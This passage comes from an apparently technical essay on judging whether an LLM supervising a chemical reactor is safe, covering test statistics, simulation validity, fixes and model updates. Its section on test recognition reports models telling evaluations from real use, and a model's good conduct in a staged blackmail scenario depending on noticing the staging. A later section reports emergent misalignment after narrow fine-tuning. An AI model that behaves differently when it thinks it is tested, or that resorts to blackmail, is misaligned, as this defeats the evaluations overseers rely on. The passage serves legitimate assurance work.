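The dossier does not specify which method produced its concept score, so the developer first has to show that the label is right. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in simple addition, where they could check every case. For example, they first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The dossier's feature may also be mislabelled and represent "the process is not responding to the valve", which was true in the failed run. If so, the supervisor would have detected the symptom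 correctly and made its mistake afterwards.

New simulations can separate these meanings. The developer should measure how strong the feature is when the valve sticks, when it works but the pipe is blocked, and when it works but the feed composition has changed. If the feature is equally strong in all three cases, "sticking valve" is the wrong label.

If the label survives, the developer can test for influence by rerunning the failed scenario many times and reducing the feature just before the supervisor writes its diagnosis:

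new activations = old activations + (new strength − old strength) × d

Here d is the feature's direction. The edit leaves everything else unchanged, including the part that the dictionary could not reconstruct. The new strength should be one that occurs in ordinary upsets with a healthy valve, because an extreme value could push the model into a state it never reaches in service. For comparison, the developer should make an edit of the same size in a random direction, and another to an unrelated fault such as "failed pump". The developer should then repeat all the edits with the prompt worded in several ways. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, an intervention to improve recognition of positive and negative reviews gained 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.

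If the supervisor stops diagnosing a valve fault when the developer reduces this feature, but not after the other edits, that would be good evidence that the concept influenced the mistake. The edit could also produce this result by acting through a route the model doesn't normally use, so the developer should also check that the feature rises and falls with the diagnosis in unedited runs. If the supervisor still diagnoses a valve fault after the developer reduces the feature, the concept may still have contributed, because a second route could be producing the same diagnosis.

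A positive result would not show why the feature became active, what else can lead the supervisor to the same command, or whether the developer's fix works. The new trend of feed composition might reduce the feature's activation, or it might leave the activation just as strong and change the command in some other way that happens to work in this scenario. The developer can measure which of these occurred, and should do so on composition changes that were not among the original 300 upsets.

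A developer who rents the model usually cannot read or edit its activations, but can still run the experiments on the written reasoning if the supplier provides the full text rather than a summary. If the developer has access to the activations, the labels and edits apply to only one version of the model, and the developer has to test them again after an update.

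## What a count of passed simulations supports

According to the dossier, the supervisor mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 abnormal situations. A developer can establish such a rate by counting outcomes, but not by explaining individual decisions. After the fix, the developer counted no failures in 300 simulated upsets. If those upsets are a fair sample of the reactor's real ones, a short formula shows how high the true failure rate could still be.

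### What 300 passes rule out

If the supervisor mishandles each upset with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n upsets in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, it would pass 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence that p is below 1 in 100. But if p were 1 in 200, five times the rate the dossier claims, it would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time.

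The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column shows how long the dossier's reactor, which has 12 abnormal situations a year, would take to produce the same number of real ones.

| Upsets passed without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Equivalent time on the reactor |
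|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 years |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 years |

The dossier's 300 passes are therefore consistent with a failure rate ten times the one claimed, which would mean a mishandled situation about every 8 years instead of every 83. They support the claim of 1 in 1,000 with only 26% confidence. The earlier record of 299 out of 300 is even weaker evidence, because a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.6%.

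A developer planning a larger campaign should also consider the chance of failing it. A supervisor that fails once in 1,000 upsets on average would get through 2,995 without a failure only 5% of the time. One that fails a tenth as often would do so 74% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 runs. The developer must set the plan before testing starts, because the formula no longer holds if testing continues until the count looks good.

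### When the formula applies

The formula treats each upset as a random draw from the reactor's operating profile, so each kind of upset should appear in the tests as often as it does in service. But developers usually choose tests by listing the faults they can think of and varying their size. Suppose only three of the 300 upsets were changes in feed composition. With three passes, the upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of upset is 63%. If composition changes make up a quarter of the reactor's real upsets, the overall failure rate could be 16%, even if the supervisor never makes a mistake with pumps and cooling.

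The draws also have to be independent. If the developer took 30 faults and ran each at ten severities, the 300 passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than 30 independent passes, which give a limit of 9.5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

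The supervisor must stay the same during the tests and in service. If the model version or prompt changes, the count restarts from zero. The simulator must also respond as the plant would, and the program that scores the runs must detect failures.

### How far testing can go

Two papers argued in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours, so observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one computer under test and 114 years with 10,000.

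Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

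The other shortcut was to have several separately written programs vote. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them will almost never fail together. But suppose two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 300. When Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A developer who lets three LLMs vote on each command faces the same problem, perhaps a worse one, since the models were trained on much the same text.

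Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a simple rule. If an assessor begins with no opinion about a system, and it then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 300 passes, the dossier's supervisor has an even chance of handling the next 300 situations correctly and a 96% chance of handling the next year's 12 correctly. A vendor with fifty such reactors faces 600 situations a year and has a one-in-three chance of a year without a failure. An assessor with no other evidence would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of another billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that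 it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The dossier's claim is much more modest, and the supervisor acts only about once a month. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. LLM tests take longer, but at the 33-second average that Vyas and colleagues measured, 2,995 runs would take little more than a day. Alhazmi paid $2.32 for each simulated two-day episode with his main model, so 2,995 episodes would cost about $7,000. That is almost nothing by process-industry standards, and a developer who stops at 300 should have to explain why.

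Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They observed that cheap computing had made very long test campaigns feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and scoring were trustworthy.

### Rare-event simulation

Most ordinary test runs simulate upsets that the supervisor handles easily. Rare-event methods concentrate the runs where failures are likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for this uneven sampling. Physicists developed these methods around 1950 to calculate how much radiation passes through a shield.

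Importance sampling changes how often each upset appears in the tests. Suppose the size of a feed disturbance follows a bell curve, and the supervisor fails whenever the disturbance is more than four standard deviations above average. That happens about once in 32,000 upsets. The developer can centre the simulated disturbances on four standard deviations, so that about half the runs fail, and give each failure a weight:

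weight = probability of this disturbance in service / its probability in the tests

The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the true failure rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 7% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 7 million runs for the same precision.

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose one upset in ten pushes the reactor's pressure halfway to the trip point. The developer saves the state of the simulation at that moment and restarts many runs from there. If one in ten of these gets three-quarters of the way, and one in ten of those goes on to trip, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000. With 300 runs at each stage, the standard error is about 30% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 11,000 runs to match it. The randomness of an LLM's output helps because it makes the restarted runs take different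 courses.

Both methods work best when the developer already knows how failures happen. In the bell-curve example, the shifted tests almost never include a disturbance below average. If the supervisor also mishandles small drops, the estimate will miss those failures and still look precise. The dossier's failure may have been of this kind, since a composition change can resemble a sticking valve without being large. Rare-event methods can measure how often a known type of failure occurs, but they do not reduce the 2,995 passes needed to rule out failures that nobody expects.

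### Adding other evidence to the count

An assessor may have other reasons to trust a system, such as its record on similar reactors. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor states how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests, then uses the results to update those probabilities. For an LLM supervisor, nobody could justify all of these initial probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements about them and assumes the worst about the rest.

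Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how this works. Suppose that before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that the supervisor fails at most once in 10,000 upsets. In the worst case that fits this statement, there is a 75% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 25% chance that it is just above the claimed 1 in 1,000. After n passes, the confidence that the claim holds is then

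0.75 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.999ⁿ)

The dossier's 300 passes raise the assessor's confidence from 75% to 80%. Reaching 95% takes 2,050 passes, about a third fewer than without the prior evidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 3,270 passes to reach 95%.

Assuming a full prior distribution for the failure probability can make passed tests look like much stronger evidence than they are. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands a system must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor initially treats every failure probability as equally likely, the number is 4,602. When they kept only that prior's chances that the failure probability lies below 1 in a million, above 1 in 10,000, or in between, the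 number rose to 46,861, because most of the apparent strength of the first result had come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

The prior confidence also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded all n times it was used. With no other information, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A vendor whose last ten supervisors all met their targets could therefore claim a 92% chance that the next one will too, if it is the same kind of product. It is hard to argue that it is the same kind when the plant and prompt are different and the model is probably newer.

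Salako and Zhao also found that a long run of passes can eventually reduce confidence if the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent. In a simplified example, an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the supervisor is good, with 1 failure in 10,000 upsets, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with 1 in 100. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests cannot detect failures, because the upsets are too easy or the scoring program misses mistakes. After 1,000 passes, confidence that the supervisor is good rises to 99.4%. After 30,000 it is down to 94.6%, and after 100,000 it is back at 90%. Even a good supervisor should have failed about ten times by then, so the perfect record mostly suggests that the tests cannot detect failures.

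The developer can reduce this doubt by showing that the tests can detect a bad supervisor. For example, it could run the same upsets with one supervisor that does nothing and another that always blames the valve, and check that the scoring program fails both.

### The Tennessee Eastman campaign

In a preprint published in August 2026, Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, reports one of the most careful tests of an LLM supervisor so far. The test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator and a stripping column. The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs, including valves. The process is unstable without control, and it shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high or the level in any of three vessels goes out of range.

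The supervisor could change nine setpoints, start one of four prepared procedures, or switch on two protective functions that the basic loops lacked. One of these corrects the composition of the reactants, and the other cuts production as the plant approaches a limit. The supervisor could also do nothing or order a shutdown. Alhazmi prepared 13 scenarios:

- Five were disturbances that the basic loops could handle alone.
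- Five led to a trip unless something intervened.
- Three were changes in the required product grade that the basic loops could not follow.

Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, which gave 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each. An episode counted as a pass if the plant neither tripped nor shut down, even if the product was off its target. The fourth column gives the upper limit, calculated with the formula as if the 39 episodes were independent.

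| Supervisor above the basic loops | Passed, of 39 | Trips | 95% upper limit | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 15 | – | – |
| Conventional advanced control | 39 | 0 | 7.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 | 7.4% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | 11.6% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 15.3% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 7.4% | $0.07 |

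The comparison with the basic loops is convincing. The loops tripped in all 15 episodes that needed intervention, and the main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, tripped in none. Alhazmi fixed the scenarios and the prompt before the campaign, reported every episode and published the code. The four LLM configurations tripped three times in 156 episodes, each time for a different reason.

When the reactant composition changed while the plant was running at high production, Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the production-cutting function and kept adjusting setpoints, but did not correct the composition. The level in the stripping column rose until the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. With the same disturbance and noise, Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the composition change, switched on the composition correction and cut production in steps, and the plant ran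 for the full 48 hours.

GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario that needed no action. The feed composition was varying at random, and the basic loops were compensating. The model diagnosed several simultaneous faults, switched on both protective functions, cut production and moved setpoints. These changes upset the vessel levels, and the stripping column drained until the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

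In its other failure, GLM-5.2 began with the right diagnosis and the right action. It then switched to the wrong diagnosis that the plant was losing feed, and the setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripping column.

Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of these interventions did serious harm, but quiet periods are much more common than upsets on a real plant. If a reactor had 100 minor disturbances a year and the supervisor caused a trip in one of every 60, it would cause more than one trip a year. That rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event and pools four configurations. Still, the dossier's claim covers only the 12 situations a year that the basic loops cannot correct, so a supervisor could meet it and still shut down the plant when no action was needed.

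The 7.4% limit for the main model is also too low, because the three runs of a scenario differ only in measurement noise and the model's own randomness. If the runs of each scenario always passed or failed together, there would be only 13 independent results, and the limit would be about 21%. Only five of the scenarios match the situations in the dossier's claim, and counting each as one independent result gives a limit of 45%. Four of those five are versions of the same composition disturbance. These limits also assume that the scenarios are a random sample, but Alhazmi set their severity so that the basic loops always tripped and conventional advanced control always survived.

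Alhazmi also tested a fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical. In the 15 episodes that needed intervention, the rule table kept the plant within its limits just as well as the LLM. The table named the right cause in only 2 of them, while the main model did so in all 15. That is a real advantage for the LLM, although an episode counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. For the safety claim, it matters more that simple rules were enough to pass. The pass count therefore cannot show that the LLM would cope with an upset for which nobody has prepared a protective function, and Alhazmi acknowledges that the benchmark contains no such upsets.

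Alhazmi concludes that the results contradict the view that LLMs are too unpredictable for safety-critical control. The results show that an LLM can do the job in simulation, but a supervisor that fails in one of every 20 upsets on average would still have a 14% chance of passing 39 independent episodes. Alhazmi does not claim a formal guarantee or a safety integrity level in the preprint.

### Whether the simulator behaves like the plant

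Engineers usually start checking a simulator by comparing its steady temperatures, flows and compositions with plant records. Then they make the same small change to the plant and the simulator, such as opening a valve by two percentage points, and see whether both respond the same way over the next few hours. For a harder check, they start the simulator from the conditions recorded at the beginning of a past upset and compare its results with what happened at the plant. They should use upsets that were not used to tune the simulator.

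These checks are weakest where the supervisor has to work. The dossier's reactor yields about 60 upsets in five years, and no owner will damage a condenser to collect more data. Any mismatch adds directly to the failure rate:

failure rate on the plant ≤ failure rate in simulation + share of situations in which the simulator passes a response that would fail on the plant

After 2,995 passes, the simulated failure rate is below 0.1%. If the simulator is misleading in 1% of situations, the real failure rate could be 1.1%, and a million further runs would only lower that to 1.0%. To show by counting alone that the simulator is misleading in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations, the developer would need to compare it with 2,995 real upsets and find no disagreement. Collecting that many would take 250 years at one reactor, or five years at fifty identical reactors. According to Alhazmi, no published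 study has measured the gap between simulation and reality for the kind of LLM control he tested.

His campaign shows how a simulator can mislead even when the plant is also simulated. The supervisor could test an action on a forecasting tool, a separate simulation that had no information about the true disturbance. In the two GLM-5.2 failures, the tool predicted that an action was safe, but the action later contributed to a trip. On a real plant, the forecast would also be wrong about things other than the disturbance.

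A simulator may leave out some faults. Alhazmi used only the disturbances built into the Tennessee Eastman model and added no sensor or actuator faults, so the campaign provides no evidence about a sticking thermometer or a drifting level gauge. Suppose two of the dossier's 12 yearly situations begin with a faulty instrument, but the developer's simulator has perfect instruments. Those two situations are then untested, and no number of passes on the other 10 can support a claim about all 12. The developer should list the upsets in the plant's records and state which of them the simulator can reproduce.

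### Whether identical runs agree

A conventional controller given the same inputs produces the same output each time, but an LLM that draws its tokens at random may not. Even with that randomness switched off, a model on a supplier's servers can answer the same prompt differently, because the servers process requests in varying batches, which changes how numbers are rounded. In the mixing-tank tests by Vyas and colleagues, the older model succeeded in 51 of 60 runs, or 85%. A large campaign would reveal that failures occur at this rate, but the same model could easily pass all five runs of a small test.

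Alhazmi drew one response from the model at each decision and stored it. Anyone can replay the stored responses and get the same results, which is useful for auditing. But a replay cannot show whether the model would decide the same way again, and Alhazmi states that he did not draw new responses to the same inputs. The difference between high and low effort, for example, rests on one episode of each, so some or all of it could be chance.

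Repeated runs of a scenario add less information than new scenarios. If S scenarios run R times each, they are worth roughly

S × R / (1 + (R − 1) × ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For Alhazmi's 13 scenarios and three repeats, this gives 39 runs if ρ is 0 and 13 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, it gives 19.5 and an upper limit of about 14%.

A developer with money for 3,000 runs should simulate 3,000 different upsets once each to estimate the overall failure rate. A smaller set of repeats is still useful because it shows whether failures are concentrated in certain scenarios or spread across all of them. A supervisor that fails every time in one scenario out of 100 has the same average failure rate as one that fails 1% of the time in every scenario. Engineers may be able to identify the dangerous scenario and keep the first supervisor out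 of it, but the second could fail in any scenario.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is in one. In 2025, Joe Needham and others asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail scenario described earlier depended partly on signals inside the model that the scenario was staged.

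That scenario was about misconduct, and a model supervising a plant has no obvious reason to perform worse on real equipment. It might still do so by accident. For instance, it might treat an alarm in simulation as an exercise with a known answer, but treat the same alarm in service as an emergency that calls for an immediate shutdown. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a model supervising process control.

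The Tennessee Eastman process has a related weakness as a test, because researchers have written about it since 1993 and a complete control strategy for it appeared in 1996. Alhazmi gave the models neither that strategy nor the reasoning behind it, but both may have been in their training data. If so, the models could have recalled some of the correct diagnoses, and the results would then overstate how well the same models would do on a plant that nobody has written about. The dossier's reactor is less exposed to this problem if its design is confidential.

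The developer can test whether the supervisor recognizes simulations by giving it recorded upsets from the real reactor and simulated ones in the same format, and asking which are which. If it cannot tell, it is less likely to be treating simulations as a special case. The developer can also run the same upset with and without obvious signs of a simulation, such as round numbers, regular timestamps or the word "scenario" in the prompt. If the supervisor's commands change when those signs are removed, the 300 passes show only how it behaves in tests, and the developer has to repeat the tests with realistic inputs.

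## What running the simulations again after a fix shows

The dossier's developer responded to the one failure by adding a feed-composition trend to the supervisor's input, and the same 300 upsets then all passed. An assessor would like this second run to answer three questions:

- Has the observed failure gone?
- Has its whole class gone, which here means misread changes in feed composition?
- Has the fix broken anything that used to work?

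Running the same upsets again can show whether the observed failure is gone, but one pass is not enough because the supervisor samples its tokens at random. If it mishandled an upset in one run out of five and the fix had no effect, it would still pass a single rerun 80% of the time. Fifty passes in a row would put the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that upset at 5.8%.

The rerun also gives some evidence about whether the fix broke anything. The new version passed all 299 upsets that the old version had passed. By the pass-count formula in the previous section, the fix has broken at most about 1% of the situations that the supervisor used to handle. This holds only if the 299 are a fair sample of those situations and the developer did not adjust the fix after seeing the results. Even then, that limit is ten times the failure rate that the dossier claims for all causes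 together.

Rerunning the simulations shows almost nothing about how the new version handles composition changes in general. The set contains one such change that the old version failed to handle, and perhaps a few others that it handled correctly. The new version may still fail when a change is larger or slower, or when it happens while a pump is failing.

### A system with 300 faults

A clean rerun can be misleading. Suppose a supervisor has 300 separate faults, each of which makes it mishandle a different kind of situation. If each kind accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the situations it meets, the supervisor fails about 3% of the time.

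The developer tests it on 300 situations drawn at random. About nine end in failure, nearly always because of nine different faults. The developer fully repairs all nine, with no side effects, and reruns the same 300 tests, which all pass. But 291 faults remain, so the true failure rate is still about 2.9%. Applying the pass-count formula to the rerun gives an upper limit of 1.0%, about a third of the true rate.

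Nobody cheated in this example, and every repair worked. The count is still misleading because the developer chose the repairs to make the supervisor pass these 300 situations. On 300 new situations, the repaired supervisor would again fail about nine times, and its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 7,000.

Testing and repairing improves such a system, but slowly. If the developer draws new situations every time and repairs every fault perfectly, about 300 × exp(−N/10,000) faults remain after N tests. Reducing the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 takes about 34,000 tests, and the developer then still has to demonstrate that rate.

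The dossier's developer found only one failure. Two different kinds of supervisor could produce that result. One has a single fault that causes failure in 1 of 300 situations, so repairing it leaves no faults. The other has 33 faults that each cause failure in 1 of 10,000 situations, so repairing one leaves a failure rate of 0.32%, more than three times the rate claimed. Both would pass the rerun. Testing on 300 new upsets would hardly distinguish the two, because the second supervisor would have a 38% chance of passing every one. With 3,000 new upsets, that chance falls to about 1 in 15,000.

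### Repairing until everything passes

The pass-count formula works only if bad systems usually fail the test. But a developer who keeps fixing the system and rerunning the same tests until they all pass will eventually report 300 passes whether the true failure rate is 3% or 0.03%, so the report gives no information about that rate.

Using new upsets in every round does not fully solve this. If the supervisor fails once in 100 upsets and the repairs do nothing, it still has an even chance of passing at least one of 14 campaigns of 300 upsets.

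*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this problem for a nuclear reactor's protection software. The utility had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. One proposal for what to do after a failure was to fix the fault, treat the software as new and repeat the original test. This is strict in giving no credit for earlier passes, but it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign that the software is poor.

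Littlewood and Wright proposed counting every demand since the first test began, including the failures, as if the repairs had achieved nothing. The total then depends on the number of failures so far:

| Failures so far | Total demands needed for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

If the first failure comes at demand 1,000, the repaired software has to handle 5,635 more demands without failing, which is longer than the original test. If it comes at the very end of the original test, 2,033 more are enough. An unreliable system may never finish, because each new failure lengthens the test.

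At the 95% confidence level used for the dossier, one failure raises the required total from 2,995 upsets to about 4,740. The developer has run 300 with one failure, so the repaired supervisor would need to pass about 4,440 new ones. This rule is lenient in one respect, because Littlewood and Wright left out the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault. For an LLM, how likely that is depends heavily on the kind of repair.

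### How far each kind of fix reaches

An engineer who changes a simple controller can calculate the side effects. Suppose the temperature loop described earlier swings too much, and the engineer halves the controller gain from 2 to 1. The loop function becomes 0.2·exp(-s)/s. The gain margin doubles from 3.9 to 7.9, and the phase margin rises from 67 to about 79 degrees. But a lasting disturbance now produces twice as much accumulated error before the loop corrects it. These results apply wherever the linear model holds, and the engineer can calculate them without the old test results.

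No similar calculation exists for an LLM supervisor, so an assessor has to ask which parts of the system the fix leaves alone.

Adding a rule to the action validator is the fix that changes the least. The model and its prompt stay the same, and the plant behaves differently only after the new rule rejects an action. The developer can therefore run the stored proposals from old simulations through the rule. If it rejects none of the actions in a run, the old result still stands. Otherwise, the developer has to simulate the run again from the first rejection, partly because the model may respond to it. In the Tennessee Eastman study, the validator returned the reasons for a rejection to the model, which could revise the action once.

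A new rule can also do harm. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can take the safe action itself. Apart from unlikely exceptions, the new system fails only where the old one would have failed. A validator that can only block actions can cause new failures, because the blocked action may be the one the plant needs. For example, a rule against cutting production by more than 10% an hour would prevent many needless losses but would also block an emergency cut.

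Nobody seems to have published an experiment on adding a validator rule to an LLM supervisor. In the closest test, Alhazmi removed the rules instead. His main model passed all 39 episodes both with and without the validator, including the three in which the validator had originally rejected a proposal.

A change to the input or the prompt can affect every decision, because the model computes each token from everything before it. In April 2026, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. According to LeadDev, the instruction limited the assistant to 25 words between tool calls. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the assistant's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

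That instruction was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints from users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic says its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The dossier's developer could miss side effects in the same way, because the composition trend now appears in every prompt and the only check for side effects was an existing set of tests.

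Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, such as a few hundred composition changes with the correct response. This alters parameters that the model also uses for everything else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the damage from such narrow training as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different training schedules on one narrow task but found no strong example of a schedule that taught the task just as well with less damage elsewhere.

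Fine-tuning a model on correct examples of reactor control is unlikely to make it malicious, but the experiments show that fine-tuning can affect a model's behavior on subjects the training examples never mention. Because the damage is uneven, a few spot checks on other kinds of upset could easily miss it.

A new model version from the supplier may change everything at once. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for answers that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. On one set of short programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks that counted, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these. Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the tasks the old version had solved. One task was to count the collisions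 when n cars drive towards n others. The old version gave the correct formula, n², and the new one gave n(n − 1)/2. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the failures.

Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict which situations a model will start getting wrong after an update, such as checking for low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in the probabilities between versions. No method worked best on every task and update, and the methods need access to the model's internals. Larger models with extended reasoning may lose fewer old abilities than these small ones, but a developer would have to show that.

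Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour without releasing a new version. LeadDev reports that the Claude Code complaints began after Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic's changes did not affect developers who called the model directly through its programming interface. Low effort may also have caused one of the trips in the Tennessee Eastman campaign. A safety case that names only the model version would not record a change in its settings.

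### A changed summary in the Tennessee Eastman study

Alhazmi reports a real fix that closely resembles the dossier's. His supervisor receives a summary of the plant's state instead of the raw measurements. The original summary gave the remaining margin to each safety limit and the time until the plant would reach it, but for production targets it gave only the setpoint and the measured value.

Three scenarios required a new product grade, which is the percentage of one component in the product. To reach it, the supervisor had to switch on the function that corrects the reactants' composition. In one scenario it never did so. Alhazmi then added a field that states the deviation from each target, and ran the three scenarios again:

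| Required change of grade | Function switched on, old summary | Final error, old summary | Function switched on, new summary | Final error, new summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% to 40% | 0 of 3 runs | 13.6 points | 3 of 3 runs | 0.2 points |
| 54% to 65% | 3 of 3 runs | 0.4 points | 3 of 3 runs | 0.4 points |
| 54% to 40%, with a disturbance | 3 of 3 runs | 0.2 points | 3 of 3 runs | 0.2 points |

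The fix clearly resolved the observed failure. Correct tracking rose from 6 of the 9 episodes to all 9, and the model explicitly diagnosed the change of target. There is little evidence that the fix prevents similar failures, because all three improved episodes repeat one scenario. If the model overlooks any target when it has to work out the deviation itself, the new field should also help with a missed production rate or a smaller change of grade, but neither case was among the nine episodes.

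Alhazmi argues that the fix leaves results in the other ten scenarios unchanged, because the plant meets its targets there and the new field shows no deviation, but he does not report rerunning them. His reasoning may fail in dangerous upsets, where the model often cuts production on purpose. If the commanded rate stays the same, the new field will show a shortfall, which might lead the model to restore production too early. Testing this with thirty more episodes, at his price of $2.32 each, would have cost about $70.

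Alhazmi had kept the benchmark scenarios out of his work on the prompt, and he reports results with and without the new field. But once a failure in a scenario has led to a change in the system, that scenario is no longer an independent test of the change.

### How much the old evidence is still worth

A fix leaves much of the supervisor unchanged, so a developer may ask to count the tests that the old version passed as partial evidence for the new one. Salako and colleagues explain that the standard IEC 61508 allows this only when the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider the rule too strict because small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. It is harder to determine how much weight the old tests should get.

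Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor may conclude from a stated confidence in the old system and a stated confidence that the new system is no worse. They assume the worst about everything else, as in the conservative methods of the previous section.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 1% and 10% doubts do not overlap, which leaves an 89% chance that both statements are true. In the other 11% of cases, the new system might fail every time. Before any new tests, its expected failure rate is therefore

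0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 11.1%

Passed tests soon rule out such a terrible system. The worst-case figure falls to 0.5% after 10 passes and 0.104% after 1,000. But it never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system was better than that.

Because of this floor, the dossier's old evidence barely supports its claim. The 299 passes out of 300 give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1.6%. An assessor who starts with only that bound and the belief that the fix did no harm can never get the worst-case figure below 1.6%, which is 16 times the claimed rate. The developer would do better to set the old record aside and count only new passes.

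The floor disappears if the assessor can justify some confidence that the old system had no faults. That may be possible for a short protection program, but hardly for an LLM.

Another approach is to estimate how likely each possible failure rate was for the old system and start with the same estimates for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the fix did no harm. If the old system was very bad, the new one may be only moderately bad. A moderately bad system can pass many more tests than a very bad one before it fails, so a run of passes rules out less than the assessor thinks.

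Combining old evidence in this cautious way can even increase the amount of testing needed. In one of their examples, an assessor who was 90% sure of the improvement needed 100,000 passes to support a failure rate of about 1 in 9,000, while a simple count at 99% confidence needed about 40,000. An assessor who was certain of the improvement needed only 100,000 passes instead of 175,000 to support a rate of about 1 in 38,000. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% confidence in improvement as a cautious figure, since programmers improve a program more often than they damage it.

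### A retest that can count

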